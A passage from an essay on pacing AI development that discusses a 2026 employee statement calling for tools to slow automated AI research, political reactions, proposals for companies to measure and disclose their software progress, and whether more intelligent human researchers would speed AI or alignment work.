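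AI companies can restrict that last source of help themselves. Willison (2026) reported that the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes measures that make Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Jeremy Howard objected that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should keep its own staff from using it. He is right about the overall pace, because if reasoning drives progress, limiting only outsiders' access mainly increases the company's lead.

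### The 2026 statement on pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government for help in preparing for a possible slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they warn that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask for an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, printed the full text in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, and put the number of signers at about 1,337. Those he lists include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

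The Decoder pointed out that the statement calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that its signers disagree with one another. They agree, however, that no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, and that OpenAI said it had helped shape the statement's wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as believing that AI may at some point accelerate its own development so much that the world will need to set the pace.

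Politicians were divided over slowing AI development. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had built an "automated research intern".

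The statement doesn't specify what the tools would measure, and the choice depends on what limits progress. If experiments limit it, inspectors could set the pace by metering the compute that companies use for research. If reasoning limits it, inspectors would also need to know how many AI researchers a company runs, what those researchers work on and how fast the company's software improves. Eth and Davidson proposed in 2025 that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. They also suggested that companies commit in advance not to exceed some pace, such as five times the recent pace, without specific safeguards. These measures work under either explanation because they track the improvement itself, but they depend on honest reporting, since only the company can see most of the relevant data.

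### More intelligent human researchers

The armchair-insight model also implies that AI would advance faster if its human researchers were more intelligent. Companies already act on this by competing for the most able people. Embryo selection or gene editing might one day raise intelligence, but children born this way would need at least two decades to become researchers.

The likely benefit of greater intelligence depends on whether it improves research taste or only has the effect of adding staff. In the AI Futures Project's formula, one standard deviation of research taste multiplies the value of each experiment by about 1.5. If greater intelligence raised everyone's taste by that much, research would go about 1.5 times as fast. If it only had the effect of adding 50% more staff, the constant-elasticity formula with *ρ* at −0.2 gives a speed-up of about 1.2. Both figures are small compared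 with what people expect from automated researchers.

Yudkowsky has favoured making people more intelligent so that they can solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. This would help most if alignment were more like mathematics than AI development is, because extra intelligence would then speed up alignment work more than AI development. Pope expects alignment to be largely empirical, with people learning by trial which kinds of training make a model behave well. If he is right, more intelligent researchers would speed up both kinds of work by similar amounts, and the same supply of chips would limit both.
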